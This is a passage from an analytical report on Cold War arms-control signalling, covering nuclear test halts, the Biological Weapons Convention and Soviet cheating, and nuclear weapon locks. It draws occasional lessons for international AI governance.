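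*Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023) describes a quick Soviet response to Kennedy's speech. Moscow stopped jamming American radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, printed the full text in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*, and paused its own tests without announcing it. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 25 July they and Britain completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The next day Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

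These events resembled a strategy the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed, called "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction", or GRIT. A state announces a new, peaceful policy and takes a step large enough for its rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites a response without specifying one, because a tense rival would probably find any particular demand excessive. If the rival responds, the state takes a somewhat larger step. If not, the state keeps taking small ones until the rival can no longer dismiss the change. If the rival acts aggressively, the state gives a measured response that shows it is not weak but leaves room for more progress.

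GRIT relies on repeated steps, whereas in Kydd's trust model one step of the right size can separate restrained states from exploitative ones. An exploitative state could easily take GRIT's first step, so the rival learns something only if the steps continue and become harder to imitate.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated 1963 as a test of this idea in his article "The Kennedy Experiment". The Soviet Union answered Kennedy's speech with steps of its own, and in the following months each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons. Both also pulled back some troops in Central Europe. According to Bunn, neither side verified these cuts or negotiated them in detail. Khrushchev called the approach "a policy of reciprocal example".

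Etzioni thought the process slowed that autumn because its success was raising Western hopes faster than the administration liked. West Germany also objected, and an election year was approaching. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* adds that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Johnson.

There are good reasons to doubt that the pledge caused the treaty. Eight months before the pledge, the Cuban missile crisis had brought both countries close to nuclear war. An essay in The New York Review of Books gives the crisis as one reason for the treaty and Khrushchev's need to escape the expense of the arms race as another. In the same speech as the pledge, Kennedy announced that Khrushchev had already agreed to hold test ban talks in Moscow, and he described the hotline as an existing proposal. The pledge therefore cannot explain the agreement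 to hold talks or the hotline proposal, since both came before it.

Khrushchev's earlier behaviour also suggests that something other than the pledge had changed. In April 1959 the United States offered to ban only atmospheric tests, and he rejected the idea as "deceptive". In 1963 he accepted much the same terms. Such a ban was easy to verify in both years, so better monitoring does not explain the change. The missile crisis might explain it, as might the end of the Soviet Union's own large series of atmospheric tests in December 1962.

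Private contacts also helped. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and peace activist who had visited Khrushchev that spring, urged Kennedy to give the speech and drafted some of the ideas in it. Bunn notes that Kennedy's team also consulted the Soviets informally beforehand. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" Speech* reports that Kennedy kept the text from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment in case they tried to stop it. The private contacts complicate Etzioni's test, but they do not make the pledge irrelevant. A government that knows a gesture is coming, and roughly what the other side means by it, is less likely to misread it.

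The pledge probably improved the mood and may have sped up talks that both leaders already wanted. Soviet propaganda about disarmament grew harsher in the spring of 1963 and more restrained from June, which fits that view. Khrushchev's praise is weaker evidence, because he had just concluded a treaty and had good reason to flatter the president, who needed to get it through the Senate.

### Gorbachev's halt of 1985–87

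On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States continued to test, but he extended the halt several times. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, three weeks after the first American test of that year.

American officials gave several reasons for refusing. *Reagan not ready yet* (1985), a newspaper report from that August, quotes President Reagan's claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in modernising its weapons, which would have made a halt convenient for Moscow. The White House also recalled, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1985), that the Soviet Union had ended the earlier moratorium in 1961 with some 40 explosions in a few weeks. That decision was thus still damaging Soviet credibility 24 years later, under a leader who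 had played no part in it.

The Americans also said that they could not verify a halt. On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors could visit the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the halt as propaganda, suddenly began to listen. But two weeks later the White House called verification an issue "quite separate from that of a moratorium". It said the United States would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack. Officials also wanted tests for Reagan's space-based missile defence system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

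This suggests that a more convincing Soviet signal would not have been enough to end American testing, because Washington preferred to continue regardless of what Moscow did. Washington's public doubts about Soviet motives may therefore have mattered less than they seemed to.

Officials expressed the same doubts in private. In August 1986 Reagan's adviser Jack Matlock called the halt the "centerpiece of the Soviet propaganda offensive" (*Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*). He thought Gorbachev could prove his sincerity by accepting American proposals on verification, reducing weapons and ending the war in Afghanistan. FBIS (1986), the American service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged Gorbachev had aimed his latest extension of the halt mainly at Reagan's critics in the West.

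Soviet records are less one-sided. The Hoover Institution's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* includes a paper on nuclear and space weapons that Soviet officials drafted before Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. A test ban came first in that paper. If the halt had been only for show, officials would have had little reason to give the subject such prominence in a private paper.

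The National Security Archive (2016) gives a similar account of Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons, which included a test ban. The military and diplomatic officials who drafted it thought that the Americans would almost certainly refuse and that the Soviet Union would gain a propaganda advantage. Gorbachev saw it as a way to restart negotiations, so American officials who called the plan propaganda were right only about its drafters. Reagan was more open to the plan than his Pentagon advisers were. He wrote in his diary that if it was a publicity stunt, the Soviets would reveal that themselves.

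### The part played by seismic monitoring

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The aim, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to show that verification was no obstacle to a halt. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* reports that American university researchers had the first station running near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan by 9 July. The following year they and Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity.

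Soviet leaders had refused for decades to let foreigners near nuclear test sites, so their consent to monitoring was probably better evidence of a change in policy than the halt itself. It did not persuade the United States to join the halt. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* reported that the US government still doubted that it could detect violations and still considered some tests necessary.

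van der Vink and Paine go further. They argue that American opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw. Detection of very small or muffled explosions really was difficult, so the objection was not empty. But the government would have wanted to test even with perfect seismometers. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, put the two sides of the matter together: unreliable monitoring had been both a cause of distrust and a pretext for delay.

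The monitoring work did help bring two more modest treaties into force in 1990. Both dated from the 1970s and limited the size of underground explosions, and the two governments renegotiated their verification rules before ratifying them.

### Which Soviet steps changed American minds

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines what American leaders and intelligence agencies treated as evidence of Soviet intentions. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and covers two American administrations and Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. In Yarhi-Milo's view, Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 required too little sacrifice to count as costly signals, though the steps that followed required more.

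Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted an American proposal to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. The treaty required the Soviet Union to give up more than the United States did. In 1988, Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, independent courts and term limits for officials. These two events persuaded both men that Soviet aims had changed.

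Those political reforms are some of the best historical evidence that a rival can learn about a state's foreign policy from its choices at home. Reagan believed that communist ideology caused Soviet expansion, so reforms that weakened the party's hold on power seemed relevant to Soviet foreign policy. A rival could draw a similar inference from an AI testing law only if it already had a theory linking such laws to foreign policy.

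Reagan also relied on evidence that required less sacrifice from Gorbachev. He liked Gorbachev after four summit meetings, and he was impressed that people whose names he had privately handed over began to receive permission to leave the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders give extra weight to such vivid, personal information, even when the sender gives up little to provide it.

Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until November 1987, drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had abandoned its "long-term aggressive designs". He had started with a darker view of the Soviet Union than Shultz had, and had met its leaders less often than Reagan or Shultz. Because his private papers remain classified, Yarhi-Milo had to infer his views from memoirs and interviews.

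Intelligence agencies based their estimates mainly on Soviet military strength and treated Gorbachev's arms control offers as a way to gain time and weaken Western support for new weapons. Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds by mid-1988, but the agencies did not revise their view of Soviet goals until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, the agencies still warned in an estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

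A test halt removes no warheads, so agencies that judged intentions by counting weapons had little reason to give it weight. If today's agencies assess AI the same way, they will count chips and data centres and largely ignore a rival's safety laws. A president who has just had a friendly summit might give those laws much more weight.

### The 1992 law and the treaty that followed

The United States stopped testing by law in 1992. Gorbachev had announced a new one-year halt in October 1991, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. Congress then attached testing restrictions to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October although he disliked the restrictions.

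The law stopped all American tests for nine months. After that it allowed at most 15, mainly to check the safety of existing weapons, and it prohibited tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. It also required the president to report on plans for a worldwide ban by the same date.

This is the closest historical case of a domestic safety law preceding an international commitment. President Clinton used none of the 15 tests the law permitted, even after China tested in October 1993. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994. On 24 September 1996, six days before the law's deadline, Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions.

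The law may have made the American position at the talks more believable, because other governments could see the United States already managing without tests. But it did not lead every rival to stop. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, recalls that China and France strained the talks by announcing that they needed more tests before signing. France carried out its last test in January 1996 and China in July. Both collected the data they wanted before accepting the ban, much as the superpowers had in 1958.

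Russia, the rival that mattered most, halted its tests before the United States passed its 1992 law, the reverse of the order expected if the law had simply been a signal to Russia. American supporters of the law cited the Russian halt. The end of the Cold War had also made new warheads less urgent for both countries. The law was as much a response to Russian restraint as a signal inviting it.

In October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass. Opponents argued that it would make the arsenal harder to modernise and that other countries could cheat without detection, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The 1992 law restricting American tests had needed only a simple majority, and it passed when Democrats controlled Congress. By 1999 Republicans controlled the Senate,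 and the treaty would have made the restriction permanent. A foreign government that had taken the 1992 law as a sign that the United States would ratify the treaty would have been wrong.

The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since September 1992. A US law prohibited further tests unless another country tested, and the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998 lifted that prohibition. Every president since then has been free under that law to resume testing, but none has done so.

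The halt may have lasted because it favours the United States, which carried out 1,030 tests before it stopped, compared with China's 45. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expect other countries to follow if the United States resumes full tests, which would let them catch up on nuclear knowledge. Self-interest has kept the halt going for longer than the statute did. It also limits what rivals can learn from the halt, since an exploitative American government would have had the same reason to maintain it.

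### Testing policy since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump posted that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Some people thought he meant tests of the missiles that carry the warheads. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and the Council on Foreign Relations found eleven months later that none had taken place.

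The three countries' positions in late 2026 are as follows:

- **United States:** It has signed the CTBT but not ratified it. Trump's instruction stands alongside his energy secretary's denial, and the country has not resumed explosive tests.
- **Russia:** It ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. President Putin has said that Russia will test if the United States does, and in November 2025 he ordered officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations.
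- **China:** It has signed but not ratified, and says that it is keeping to its halt of 1996.

*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump has accused both Russia and China of testing in secret, and that both deny it. The dispute revives the technical problem of 1959, which is that a country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to help detect the decoupled tests that China is allegedly conducting. The Trump administration has also been pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*).

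Moscow presents the Senate's refusal as evidence of American intentions. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time", 2026) reports that Russian officials blame the treaty's failure to enter into force on American unwillingness to accept international limits. This argument is convenient for a government that has withdrawn its own ratification, but it has some basis, because Russia ratified the treaty eight months after the Senate vote and waited 23 years before withdrawing.

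### What the comparison supports

The receiver's interests explain the results of these halts better than the size of the sender's sacrifice does. Gorbachev made the largest sacrifice, stopping every kind of test for almost nineteen months while the United States went on improving its weapons. His halt achieved much less than Kennedy's pledge, which gave up only atmospheric tests soon after a large series had ended. Khrushchev could also stop atmospheric tests and continue underground, whereas Reagan's government wanted to keep testing in any case.

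Verification seems to have helped test halts last, but it does not seem to have been enough to start one. Suspicions of secret testing weakened the first moratorium, and a ban on atmospheric tests avoided that problem. Yet Gorbachev's offer to admit inspectors did not persuade the United States to join his halt.

These conclusions are tentative because there are so few cases. The cases were also connected, since the Soviet decision of 1961 gave Reagan an argument in 1985 and the Soviet halt of 1991 encouraged Congress in 1992. One treaty followed the missile crisis and the other followed the end of the Cold War, and these upheavals could have produced the treaties without any signal from a test halt. The record is good evidence that restraint can accompany agreement between rivals, but much weaker evidence that it causes agreement.

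A government that wants its rival to match a limit on AI could look for an activity that, like atmospheric nuclear testing, each side can see and neither badly needs. A limit on such an activity would be easier to agree on partly because most of the competition could continue. The United States carried out most of its 1,030 nuclear tests after it signed the 1963 treaty.

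## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the Soviet response

Instruments abroad can usually detect whether a state has stopped testing nuclear weapons. It is much harder to confirm that a state has given up biological weapons, because a weapons laboratory can look a lot like one that makes vaccines. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. Less than three years later, it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own programme.

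### Nixon's decision

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The following February he renounced toxins as well, poisons that living things produce. He kept American chemical weapons, promising only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones.

Renunciation made military sense because biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Much poorer countries might also be able to afford biological weapons, so a world without them suited Washington. At home, thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near the army's chemical test site in Utah, and opponents of the war in Vietnam were criticizing the use of tear gas and herbicides there. By renouncing biological weapons, Nixon could answer some of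 this criticism without giving up anything he expected to use.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the decision and wanted to keep an offensive programme, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the American effort as having "finally reached fruition" after 25 years. But a rival learns more from the future value of what a state gives up than from the state's past investment in it, and biological weapons had little future value to a country with a large nuclear arsenal. An American government that planned to exploit the Soviet Union would have had nearly the same reasons to drop them as one that planned to show restraint, so the renunciation gave the Soviets little evidence of American intentions.

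The renunciation was also hard to check. The army destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists, mostly in 1971 and 1972, and began turning its laboratories over to cancer research. But the journalists could not confirm that the army had shown them everything. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small store of toxins despite the president's order. Defensive research also continued, and it uses many of the same skills as offensive research.

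### From renunciation to treaty

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. Until then, diplomats had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. In 1967 and 1968, Washington had opposed separating them, according to slides from a talk by the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg (University of Maryland, 2013). After the renunciation, the United States had no offensive programme to protect and good reason to want a treaty that bound other countries too.

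The Soviet Union insisted on a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, when it accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone. It then settled the final wording with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told a congressional committee that the two superpowers removed two important provisions from the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research. A state that suspected cheating could still complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any investigation there.

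Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in February 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

The renunciation probably did a good deal to bring about the treaty, since it turned the United States from an opponent of the British proposal into a supporter. The evidence that it changed Soviet intentions is much weaker. Moscow waited sixteen months before changing its position, relations with Washington were improving for other reasons, and a state that intended to cheat could easily accept a treaty without inspectors.

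### When the Soviet Union decided to expand

The Soviet programme dated from 1928 but had stagnated by the late 1960s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes its revival mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov was an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. He wanted money to modernize Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed orthodox genetics. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that party leaders would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who directed the existing programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

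Accounts of when the leadership agreed to the expansion differ, sometimes within the same work.

| Date given | What happened | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–71 | The leadership decides to set up a large new programme | Zilinskas |
| 1970 or early 1971 | Ovchinnikov sends the party a memorandum urging military use of modern biotechnology | A defector who had heard about the memorandum but never read it |
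| 1971 | A top-secret edict gives military biotechnology high priority and orders the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization | Zilinskas |
| End of 1971 | The party's Central Committee approves a massive expansion | Leitenberg |
| 1972 | The new programme begins | Zilinskas and the University of Maryland slides |
| 1973 | The party and government issue a joint decree | The current head of Ovchinnikov's old institute |
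| 1974 | A further edict promotes biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry | Zilinskas |

Most of these dates fit together if they refer to different stages. Scientists lobbied in 1970 and 1971, the leadership approved the expansion by the end of 1971, and officials spent the next few years building the organizations to carry it out. This sequence is a reconstruction, because the Russian government still keeps the original decisions secret.

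If Leitenberg's date is right, the Soviet leadership approved the expansion a few months before its diplomats signed the treaty, and so would have already intended to break the treaty when they signed. This differs from the commitment problem, in which a sender makes a promise sincerely and later gives in to the temptation to break it.

### What the renunciation could mean in Moscow

Both sides of the Soviet debate over biological weapons could use Nixon's announcement. Officers who doubted the weapons' value could point out that the Americans had reached the same conclusion, and Zilinskas thinks this may have strengthened their position. Supporters of the weapons could say that the Americans were lying.

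All the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The KGB apparently never gave them any evidence. Another theory was that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. A rival could suspect the same of a government that shut down a military AI project while companies in its country kept training powerful models.

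Differences between the two political systems may have made the suspicion worse. In 1970 a US Army journal published an article speculating about future biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that officials approved of the idea. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers assumed the same was true in America, although an army journal there could print speculation that nobody in authority had endorsed.

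In August 1972 the United States tried to show that its programme had ended by giving a small Soviet delegation, led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, a tour of former weapons laboratories. Their conversion to cancer research had barely begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. It probably came too late to affect Moscow's decision to expand its own programme, and Moscow had already signed the treaty.

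But a more thorough tour might not have helped. Some Soviet leaders may have believed Nixon and seen an opportunity. The University of Maryland slides list a possible unilateral advantage among the Soviet motives, and Zilinskas argues that weapons nobody else knew about could have surprised the United States in a war. Better proof that the Americans had stopped would have made cheating more attractive to a leader who would rather build the weapons alone than have both sides abstain.

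Soviet planners also worried about China, which gave them a motive for biological weapons that no American renunciation could have removed. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and the General Staff feared a war against a country with a much larger population. A significant share of the scientists interviewed thought that China was the intended target.

### The false American reports

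From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they also used the agents to claim falsely that the United States still had a covert offensive programme. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year, before the treaty was signed.

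A trusted agent's report of a secret programme could easily outweigh a presidential announcement. Suppose Soviet analysts initially put the chance that the United States had really stopped at 50%. Nixon's announcement should not change that estimate if he would have made it whether or not the country had stopped. If the analysts then receive the agent's report, and such a report is three times as likely when a secret programme exists as when it does not, their estimate should fall to 25%.

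Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, thought the deception might have backfired. In the subtitle of *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000), he asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The title refers to Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who was secretly working for the Americans. The false reports reached Moscow while Ovchinnikov was lobbying for his programme, so the timing is at least compatible with Garthoff's suspicion.

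Some of the evidence for this theory concerns chemical weapons more than biological ones. Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* reprints a newsletter's account of a conference at which Garthoff said that a double-agent operation may have encouraged the Soviet Union to make deadlier chemical and biological weapons. He was discussing a book about Joseph Cassidy, an American sergeant whose false reports mainly concerned nerve gas. The reports may have affected the Soviet chemical programme without much affecting the biological one.

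Leitenberg concludes that the deception did not drive the decision. He interviewed former officials of the Politburo staff and the foreign ministry, as well as senior scientists in the weapons programme, and none had heard of the American reports. Neither the available Central Committee documents nor any surviving account of the 1971 memorandum mentions them. Soviet intelligence never found a site in the United States where the supposed work was taking place.

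This evidence is weaker than it appears. The documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they would not necessarily discuss an intelligence report from 1970. Very few people knew about the original decision, and Zilinskas says even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn how their leaders had reached it. Zilinskas and Leitenberg wrote a history of the programme together, so their accounts rest on many of the same interviews.

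The deception might also have helped the weapons' supporters argue for a new programme they already wanted. Zilinskas thinks alarming reports from military intelligence, Polyakov's own service, could have won over sceptical generals. But that service routinely exaggerated American capabilities and might have supplied such reports anyway. Leitenberg is probably right that the expansion would have gone ahead without the American operation. Before any false report arrived, the scientists wanted funding and the armed forces wanted to keep up with Western technology.

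Even so, the operation undermined the American signal for the officials best placed to judge it. Stopping the reports in 1971 may not have undone this. The University of Maryland slides raise the question of whether Washington sent a final message, and if so what it said. If the agents just stopped reporting, Moscow would have had no reason to stop believing their earlier reports.

### A treaty and a norm without Soviet compliance

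The convention now has more than 180 members, and no government openly defends having biological weapons. In the 1960s, by contrast, the United States published information about its own programme. The American renunciation contributed to this change by showing that a major military power could do without these weapons.

Soviet secrecy is some evidence that the norm mattered. According to Zilinskas, the biological programme had a higher classification than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Hiding it also meant giving up its deterrent value, since a country cannot deter anyone with weapons it denies having. But the leaders accepted that loss, and the norm did not stop them from building the world's largest biological weapons programme.

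Moscow learned little about American intentions from the renunciation. The renunciation was also fairly safe, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons if it was wrong about Soviet compliance. A government that gave up an AI capability would have no such protection if cheating could give its rival a permanent lead.

### Whether inspections would have changed the outcome

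The lack of inspections probably made cheating more appealing. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret as one of six factors behind the Soviet decision. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the military was content to sign because, without international controls, nobody would find out about the cheating.

Later events suggest that inspections might have restrained part of the Soviet programme. In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss destroying its biological stockpiles because negotiations on chemical weapons had raised the prospect of foreign visits. It set a timetable for removing the stocks and the equipment for filling weapons, but allowed advanced research to continue. The military won a series of extensions, and according to Leitenberg destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. The threat of inspection put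 pressure on the parts of the programme that would have been hardest to explain to a visitor. AI inspections could similarly lead a state to give up large training runs but keep smaller, secret research projects.

Inspectors in the 1970s would have had a difficult job because Biopreparat did some real civilian work as cover and much of its equipment had legitimate uses. Without a defector to tell them where to look, they might have seen only a pharmaceutical industry. When American and British experts first visited Biopreparat's sites in January 1991, they already had detailed information from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who had defected in October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reports that they left with even deeper suspicions.

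A demand for serious verification in 1971 might have led Moscow to refuse any treaty. It had rejected more than three inspections a year during the test-ban talks of 1961, and it did not accept intrusive inspection of its military sites until the late 1980s. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union could not have falsely promised to give up biological weapons, but other countries would have had no ban to join.

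Detection did not bring quick compliance either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with their Soviet counterparts as many as fifteen times. They did so privately, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev while Soviet hardliners were putting pressure on him. A state that catches its rival cheating may still give priority to other negotiations.

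Russia agreed in September 1992 to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors. Its negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and procedures first, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The talks had collapsed by 1996. Reciprocal access had made the agreement easier for Russia to sign, but it also gave Russian officials a way to block it. Other governments negotiated a verification protocol for the convention itself from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

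### Reading a rival's signature

The Soviet officials who dealt with foreigners often did not control the programme, and some knew little about it. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with Washington about biological weapons and a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which had begun near a military laboratory. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of Soviet denials. A day later the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

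That May, the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. When a senior Biopreparat official brought Karpov a draft reply, Karpov told him that he knew "none of what is written here is true". The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, had given Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's earlier role unclear. Leitenberg says the Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal and still denied it to Western leaders.

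The Soviet response of August 1990 shows how a cheating government can use offers of domestic regulation as reassurance. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, brought talking points to a meeting with the American secretary of state, James Baker. The translated text, *Biological weapons*, states "We have no biological weapons", says that Moscow was considering a law to punish anyone who broke the convention, and offers visits to any biological facility that the Americans had named. The proposed law would have put almost no constraint on the leadership, since the same officials who ran the secret programme would have had a say in whom to prosecute. The offer of visits was more serious because outsiders might discover something, as they did the following January.

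Secrecy inside a government makes it hard to know which officials stand behind an agreement it signs. A diplomat can be sincere because nobody has told them the truth, or can know the truth but lack the power to act on it. Democracies have this problem too. The FBI contradicted Nixon's policy for more than a year without his National Security Council knowing, and the CIA kept toxins that he had ordered destroyed. A foreign government that learned of either might reasonably have concluded that Nixon was lying, when he did not fully control his agencies.

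Boris Yeltsin had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In 1992 he admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, and in April he ordered the programme to end. He also promised Western leaders that he would dismiss the military officials who had run it, but he never did. Those officials had advised him to continue the programme, so foreign governments could learn more about its future from the fact that they kept their jobs than from his decree. The defence ministry's three main biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

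## Safety measures offered to rivals: nuclear weapon locks and the anti-satellite test halt

A state that stops testing nuclear weapons or gives up biological ones loses a military option. Most AI safety rules take away much less, because they are mainly meant to prevent accidents and misuse that would hurt the country adopting them. Two American measures resemble such rules more closely than arms cuts do. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the coded locks it was fitting to nuclear weapons, and in 2022 it promised to stop destroying satellites in missile tests. Both measures served American interests first, and American officials then encouraged rivals to copy them.

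### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists the people it is meant to stop: enemies, terrorists, American troops acting on their own or under pressure, and allies.

The United States originally introduced nuclear weapon locks because of its allies. By 1960 it had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces across Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases that December found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) describes the crash programme that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner,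 had prepared. In March 1963 the project received the highest national priority, according to the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

Soviet leaders could not have inferred American intentions towards their country from the locks themselves, because a president planning to attack it would have wanted firm control over the weapons just as much as one who was not.

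### What Washington told Moscow

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, told an arms-control symposium at the University of Michigan what the locks were for and roughly how they worked, but gave no designs. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would build its own, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could have killed millions of Americans and started a war that neither government wanted.

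Telling the Soviets about the locks carried little risk, because knowing the general idea of a lock does not help anyone break one. It may also have eased the Soviet fear that West Germany would get control of nuclear weapons. The locks were relevant to that fear because they were designed to stop allies from using the weapons without authorization, which an ordinary safety measure would not do.

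However, Soviet officials could not tell from a speech how widely the United States used the locks. American missile submarines went without comparable ones until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had left the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force denied this to Congress in 2014. Whoever is right, a government can install a safety device and leave it disabled, and a rival would struggle to find out. An AI company could likewise install a monitoring system and leave it switched off.

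The Soviet response is harder to trace. In the early 1960s Soviet forces relied mainly on physical custody, often storing warheads away from their missiles under separate guard. They later put coded locks on their strategic missiles, and in the 1990s Blair judged Soviet safeguards stricter than American ones. The timing is consistent with American influence, but Soviet leaders had their own reasons to worry about disobedient officers and might have adopted locks anyway.

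In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made such precautions an international commitment by signing an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its arrangements against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. But each had to improve them only "as it deems necessary", and neither gained a right to inspect the other's. The agreement was easy to believe mainly because both countries would have kept their weapons under control without it.

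### Sharing that requires trust

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied why the United States managed to share some nuclear safety technologies with its rivals but not others. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he attributes the difference to how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Sharing more complex devices requires engineers from both countries to work closely together, and each side then risks exposing sensitive information.

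This helps explain why a speech could be useful in 1962. Soviet weapons engineers could design a lock themselves once they knew that one was possible and worth having, so the Soviet Union did not need to accept American parts or let Americans near its warheads.

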